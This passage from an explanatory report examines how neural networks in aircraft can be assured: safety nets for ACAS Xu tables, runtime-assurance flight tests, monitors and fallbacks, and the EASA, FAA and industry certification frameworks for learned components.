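| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need. Their systems are much smaller than ACAS X, so the comparison overstates the saving. A plain list of the best advice at each point, using one byte per point, would give the same answers without a network and take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would cut the larger safety net to about 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the plain list, though not by much.

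The case for safety nets therefore depends on full-sized systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion points for each part of the table, compared with 53,792 here. A plain list would take over a gigabyte per part. A network could save most of that space, but their study doesn't show whether it would still be right as often.

The guarantee also holds only at the listed points. In operation, the software rounds each measurement to the nearest point, and the points for the other aircraft's bearing are 9° apart. At a range of 9,000 feet, rounding can shift the other aircraft sideways by about 700 feet. The original tables interpolate between points instead. A 2021 design that Christensen and colleagues summarise avoids this problem with a proof that the network agrees with the table throughout regions between points, but the design covered only one pair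 of speeds and one time to closest approach.

A safety net can't work for a camera, because nobody could list the possible images, let alone the right answer for each.

### Flight tests

The US Air Force already uses runtime assurance to protect human pilots. Its research laboratory, AFRL, cites automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-35 fighter as an example. When such a system predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

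Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual kind of takeover on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The aircraft followed a mixture of two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback's command

The software kept predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and raised *λ* from 0 towards 1 as the safety margin shrank. On five flights, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test they tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them.

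Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g in some of them. The software's model of the aircraft had simplified the delay between a command and its effect. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Even if the tests had been a random sample, 14 successes would rule out only failure probabilities above 19%, at 95% confidence. Singletary heads a company that develops such software. Still, having a pilot try to break the limits is a demanding test, and in earlier tests the same method stopped a small drone from over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence.

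The evidence from tests with an actual network is less detailed than the evidence from supervising people. DARPA (2020), the US defence research agency, announced that Collins, Boeing and others had demonstrated their safety technologies on an aircraft during ground operations. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a later demonstration with two Boeing test aircraft. A network planned how to avoid the other aircraft, a conventional planner prepared an alternative, and a monitor chose between them. One scenario used a deliberately defective network. Cofer's slides give no numerical results.

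### Hazards that ordinary instruments miss

Every limit in the F-16 tests concerned something that ordinary instruments measure. The monitor for the taxiing aircraft could similarly rely on a map, because runways don't move, but a map doesn't show temporary obstacles such as a baggage truck stopped on the taxiway.

If only the camera network can detect the truck, the monitor has to use the network's output, and the argument becomes circular. If the network misses the truck, it reports a clear taxiway, and from that report the monitor correctly calculates that the aircraft has plenty of room. The network's confidence doesn't help much. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU*, a paper about their company's own system, that confidence can't serve as the independent check because it shares all the model's blind spots.

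Supporters of runtime monitoring reply that the monitor can use another sensor, preferably one that works on a different physical principle. A radar, for example, only has to detect that something solid is 40 metres ahead, without recognising it as a truck, and this is much easier than driving the aircraft.

This works well for obstacles, but the two sensors can still fail together. Suppose the camera network and the radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 on average, but miss 5% in heavy rain, which occurs during 1% of taxi operations. Even if rain is the only link between their misses, about 25 obstacles in a million will be missed by both sensors, compared with one in a million if the misses were independent.

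A conventional monitor gives weaker protection when the network is supposed to be more precise than any other instrument on board. For example, a monitor could reject a runway position that differs from satellite navigation by more than 50 metres. This would catch a network that had mistaken a taxiway 200 metres away for the runway, but not a 20-metre error just before touchdown, which could put a wheel on the grass.

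### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks the input instead of the command. An out-of-distribution detector scores each image by how much it differs from the training data, and rejects the image if the score is too high. It could warn that a network trained on summer images is now receiving images of autumn leaves.

Such a detector also makes errors. If it wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary images and the camera takes ten images a second, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through. The developers could require five alarms in a row, but whatever causes one false alarm may well cause the next four. The detector also does not catch familiar-looking images that the network gets wrong.

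Some monitors come with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights and a method called conformal prediction to calibrate warnings for test pilots. In a simple version, engineers simulate 99 flights that end in a safety violation, record a danger score for each one before the violation, and set the alarm at the fifth-lowest score. If the next dangerous flight comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so there is a 5% chance that it falls below the alarm level and the pilot gets no warning.

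That is useful for warning a pilot, but it is far from the reliability required for a catastrophic failure condition. It also holds only while real flights resemble the simulated ones. This is a serious weakness in a detector of unfamiliar inputs, because the detector is needed when real flights differ from the simulations. Developers can test it only on the kinds of unfamiliar image they have thought of.

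### When taking over makes things worse

A false alarm is harmless only if the fallback is as safe as continuing. An aircraft that brakes for no reason on a taxiway loses a few seconds, but one that repeatedly abandons good landings uses up fuel and adds to the traffic around the airport.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested interventions in simulated traffic of about 65 delivery drones. A network on each drone adjusted the drone's speed to keep it at least 100 metres from the others, while satellite navigation gave false positions and speeds. One filter overrode commands that failed a safety formula. It brought no measurable improvement, even at its most cautious setting, which overrode nearly every command. Another setting, which reacted strongly to closing speed, did worse than no filter.

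Zongo and Wei explain that the filter looked only one second ahead and interrupted manoeuvres that the network had planned over many seconds. Its formula also assumed that the other drone would hold its speed, but every drone was adjusting its speed. Such a filter can have a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the filter's assumptions are true.

A different filter left control to the network but gave it as input the most dangerous traffic consistent with the uncertain measurements. Averaged over the levels of interference, near-collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per run. With perfect navigation they rose from 0.02 to 0.08, but that is roughly two versus eight in 100 runs, too few to be sure of the increase. This filter performed much better, but it has no guarantee of its own because its safety depends on how the network responds.

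Sometimes no safe fallback exists. Braking works for a taxiing aircraft because it can usually stop safely. On approach, the usual fallback is to climb away and try again, which an aircraft without engine power can't do. A driverless car that brakes may stop on a railway crossing. Engineers can sometimes trigger the fallback earlier, so that the car waits before the tracks until there is room on the other side. But if a failure removes the fallback halfway through a manoeuvre, it is too late to do this, and the outcome depends on the network being right.

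## What standards and regulators accept for learned components

EASA and the FAA agree that DO-178C alone can't cover a learned component, but neither has finished deciding what to add. EASA is drafting rules, an industry committee is drafting a standard, and the FAA works out with each applicant what evidence it will accept.

### The learned constituent

The same joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE published the statement of concerns in 2021. The committee's draft standard is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Its main new concept is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. For a runway detector, this would include the code that crops and scales the camera image, because a network trained on images cropped one way may fail on images cropped another way. A constituent can contain several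 pieces of hardware and software or be part of a single program.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the planned life cycle in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. All three work for aircraft or equipment makers.

1. System engineers give the constituent a function and a design assurance level, using the existing safety process.
2. Developers write the constituent's requirements and define its architecture.
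3. They collect, label and prepare the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
4. They design and train the model.
5. They check that the requirements are right, and that the data and the trained model meet them.
6. They show that the model keeps its performance when they map it onto the aircraft's hardware and software.
7. Software and hardware engineers then build it under the existing standards, which stay as they are.

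Dmitriev and colleagues also proposed training the network before the software process begins, but their version works only at level D, where nobody has to verify low-level requirements. ED-324 adds checks on the data and the training, so that the approach can extend to level C.

The August 2025 draft goes no higher than level C, so developers can't use the standard for a constituent that the hazard assessment puts at level A or B. The draft also covers only models that developers train on labelled examples (supervised learning) and freeze before deployment, and it leaves out information security and human factors. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, but they missed that date. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.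 It doesn't show whether the level C limit still applies.

### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the system requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. In 2020, a project by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted the V to machine learning by adding a second one, which makes a W. For a runway detector, the four strokes of the W would be:

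1. **Down.** Engineers write the requirements and the operational design domain, collect and label images, and train the network.
2. **Up.** They test the trained network on images they kept out of training.
3. **Down.** They convert the network into code for the flight computer.
4. **Up.** They test the converted network, then the constituent and the whole system, against the requirements.

EASA calls the work on the learning side learning assurance. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, lists the objectives. Many of them have a close relative in DO-178C:

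| What DO-178C requires | Closest EASA expectation | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements that comply with the system requirements | Requirements for the constituent, including performance targets and an operational design domain | Little |
| Accurate and consistent low-level requirements | Data that meet stated requirements for completeness, accuracy and labelling | Data replace most of the written detail |
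| Links from each requirement to the code | A record of how each version of the model came from its data and training runs | The record gives a weight's history but not its purpose |
| Tests based on requirements | Performance measured on independent data that reflect operating conditions | An error rate replaces a pass or a fail |
| Structural coverage | No direct counterpart, but limits on generalisation error, robustness tests and explanations of the model's results | Evidence about behaviour replaces evidence about structure |
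| Checks that the compiled code matches its source | Evidence that conversion for the aircraft did not degrade the model | Little |
| Qualification of tools whose output nobody checks | Qualification of the training software, if the developer claims credit for it | Developers can mostly avoid this by testing the trained model |

Knowing a weight's history is less useful than knowing its purpose, but it still helps. If the detector misplaces corners on wet runways, engineers can check which wet-runway images were used to train that version and whether any were mislabelled. But they can't use this history to find out whether the network contains unintended behaviour, which tracing code back to requirements can reveal.

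The objective on generalisation is the hardest to meet. EASA wants a quantified limit on how much worse the model might perform on new data. EASA's own MLEAP project obtained only inconclusive limits for deep networks.

EASA also expects explanations detailed enough for developers and certifiers to find the cause of an error, and explanations that tell a pilot how far to trust the output at that moment. If developers can't explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

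Regulators have not settled what role proof should play. The ForMuLA project linked formal methods to several of the objectives, but EASA did not use it to recommend specific methods or tools. Werner and colleagues note that regulators offer no guidelines on which tools and methods would meet the objectives. So a developer who proves that a network is robust can't look up which tests the proof replaces, as a developer of ordinary code can in DO-333.

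### Which European documents are binding

According to EASA's 2023 roadmap, the agency applies the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. These conditions bind the applicant, although the concept papers themselves are not law. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA currently accepts only applications in which no learned component has level A or B.

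EASA took the first step towards general rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges EASA to bring the Act's requirements into aviation rules, and EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications written in response. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the proposal covers two of EASA's AI levels, which are separate from design assurance levels A to E. At AI level 1 the system assists a person, and at level 2 it can act under a person's oversight. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to each branch of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

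EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and to systems that reason from stored rules and facts. It also explores AI level 3, which includes operations with no human present. Like the previous issue, it is guidance, so it doesn't entitle anyone to approval at that level.

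### The FAA's case-by-case approach

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA encourages applicants to use existing processes wherever they work and to start with low-criticality functions. It plans to limit its first approvals to "learned" models, which developers freeze before deployment, and exclude "learning" models, which keep changing in service. Where existing methods are inadequate, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance and record it in an issue paper.

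The FAA has doubts about ED-324, because the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and says less about how to evaluate the finished one. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside and outside its operational design domain.
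- **Expected error:** how wrong its predictions are likely to be, as a statistical measure.
- **Confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good a calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

This position is notable because the regulator approves conventional software largely on the record of the developer's work. It makes sense for low-criticality functions, where tests of practical length can measure the error rate. Formal methods could supply evidence on sensitivity in particular, since verifiers can already prove how far the bearing-life networks' estimates move when their inputs change.

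### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are also considering a more radical alternative to DO-178C's objectives, for software that existing standards don't suit. The applicant would argue that a product has three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
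- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX satisfied correctness but not intent, because the code correctly implemented a dangerous requirement. A branch of code that can't be traced to any requirement may violate innocuity, which DO-178C addresses with traceability and structural coverage.

The applicant chooses the evidence, so it does not have to measure code coverage, which a single image can bring to 100% on a neural network. But the regulator then has to judge whether each new argument is convincing, rather than check a familiar list of objectives.

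### GE's argument for a level A network

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tried this approach on a hypothetical function at the highest assurance level. They worked for GE companies. The FAA sponsored the study, which carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

Their system keeps an aircraft's nose aligned with the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate perception unit, which consists of an input filter and a neural network. The filter rejects abnormal images, and the network uses the rest to calculate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. The flight management computer compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Losing this steering, or steering wrongly, could be catastrophic, so Paul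 and colleagues assume level A.

They used an existing network whose creators had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 pixels to make formal verification easier. It has only about 2,300 weights. The creators trained it on 179,327 images from a flight simulator, all from the right wing of one type of aircraft on one runway. They also trained other versions on a single lighting or weather condition. The table gives the loss on test images, which combines the squared errors in distance and angle, so lower is better:

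| Test images | Trained on all conditions | Trained only on the tested condition | Trained only on afternoon images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 | 68.9 |

Training the network on all conditions helped most at night, when it did better than a version trained only on night images. Its night-time loss was still four to six times its loss in the other conditions. These figures don't show whether the network is good enough, because the study's sample requirements include calculating the angle but set no limit on the error. They also don't show how the network would perform on any other runway.

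The safety argument has a part for each property. For intent, the applicant must show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the training data suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no wrong samples. For correctness, the applicant tests the trained network and then the version that runs on the target computer. These tests must be logically independent of the development work and use separate data.

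Innocuity took the most work, because nobody can divide a network into parts that the requirements call for and parts that they don't. Paul and colleagues instead have the applicant list every way the component could contribute to a hazard, including wrong answers on normal images, and then write a requirement to address each one. Some requirements apply to the component or its training data, and others to the rest of the aircraft. In one example, the flight management computer must announce a failure if all three perception units disagree for ten cycles in a row.

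That example would miss a mistake that two networks both make at night, because they would agree and the computer would announce nothing. Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes even though they wrote their programs separately, and there is less reason to expect networks trained on similar images to differ. An announcement is also little use on an aircraft with no pilot, one of the two situations in the study. Paul and colleagues offer the redundancy only as a simple illustration, but a real level A case would need something much stronger.

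Each of the three parts also has a premise that still lacks evidence:

| Property | What the applicant would have to show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The network never receives images outside its intended scope | A definition of "abnormal" that an input filter could apply to complex images |
| Correctness | The test data represent the foreseeable conditions | An efficient way to test how representative the data are |
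| Innocuity | The list of failure conditions is complete, and a requirement deals with each | Proof that the list is complete, and a robust way to detect the network's failures during operation |

Paul and colleagues raise these problems themselves. They also don't know how to measure a network's failure probability as engineers do for an ordinary sensor, and a safety assessment would need that probability to calculate how often two perception units fail together. They usefully list what someone would have to prove for a level A network, but they don't show that anyone can prove it.

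### Road vehicles

The car industry already has a published document, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed it alongside the unfinished ED-324 in workshop slides from June 2026. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and addresses errors that arise because a model's output isn't good enough, as well as those caused by faults in software or hardware.

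Compliance is voluntary, and the larger difference from aviation is that no federal regulator in the United States approves driving software before it goes on the road. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. Companies could therefore use learned components to detect pedestrians and collect evidence in service, as Waymo has done. An aircraft developer needs the regulator's agreement before the first passenger flight, when there is no service record to use as evidence.

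### What regulators have approved

The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that advises pilots on cruising altitude. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. The function has level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this kind of evidence can show compliance. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of equipment. The approval covers a method, and Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report that the FAA has approved a product that uses it.

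Published accounts of approvals in Europe contain more forecasts than results. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) reported that Daedalean's camera system for spotting other aircraft might gain approval by early 2025. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) predicted that systems that warn of a runway overrun would come first, followed by traffic detection. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's (2026) summary of its recent work on AI, for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, listed guidance, a proposed rule and research, but no approved product.

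All of these systems advise or warn a pilot who can check the result by other means, so none of them would set a precedent for a network that steers an aircraft.

### The argument over level C

The committee defends its limit as protection against "novelty uncertainties". EASA similarly cites its lack of operational experience with machine learning and the absence of accepted techniques for assuring it at higher levels. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is even more cautious. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority.

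Industry argues that learned components need no different treatment because the safety process already accounts for what a function can do to the aircraft. Kyle Ford takes this view in proposing to judge a frozen network by its behaviour. At the panel that Evans reports, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation added that other hardware and software should surround the model, detect its faults and fall back to a safe mode. On this view, a network inside a well-designed system needs no special limit.

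So far, neither EASA nor the FAA has lowered the required level just because the learned part belongs to a larger system. Their caution is reasonable for a camera network, since a monitor protects the aircraft only from errors that another instrument can detect.

Judging a component by its behaviour also becomes impractical at about the level where the draft stops. A hundred computers could finish the failure-free test for a major failure condition (level C) in about four months, but they would need 34 years for a hazardous one (level B). The committee doesn't give test length as a reason for stopping there, but it is a stronger reason than novelty, because the test will take just as long once the technology is familiar.

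The argument is weaker for networks with few inputs. Verifiers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks across whole regions of their inputs, and a safety net can correct a network at every point of a table. A limit based only on the design assurance level excludes both these networks and runway detectors from levels A and B, even though much better evidence is available for the networks with few inputs. Regulators could instead base the limit on the evidence an applicant can produce, but they would first have to decide how much weight to give a proof about a network.

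According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's proposed third issue, EASA would also relax the requirements by one level for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A dedicated board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. If EASA adopts the idea, some functions could move from level B to level C, where the draft of ED-324 would cover them. The applicant would have to weigh the accidents the system prevents against those it causes, and both numbers are hard to estimate before the system has flown.
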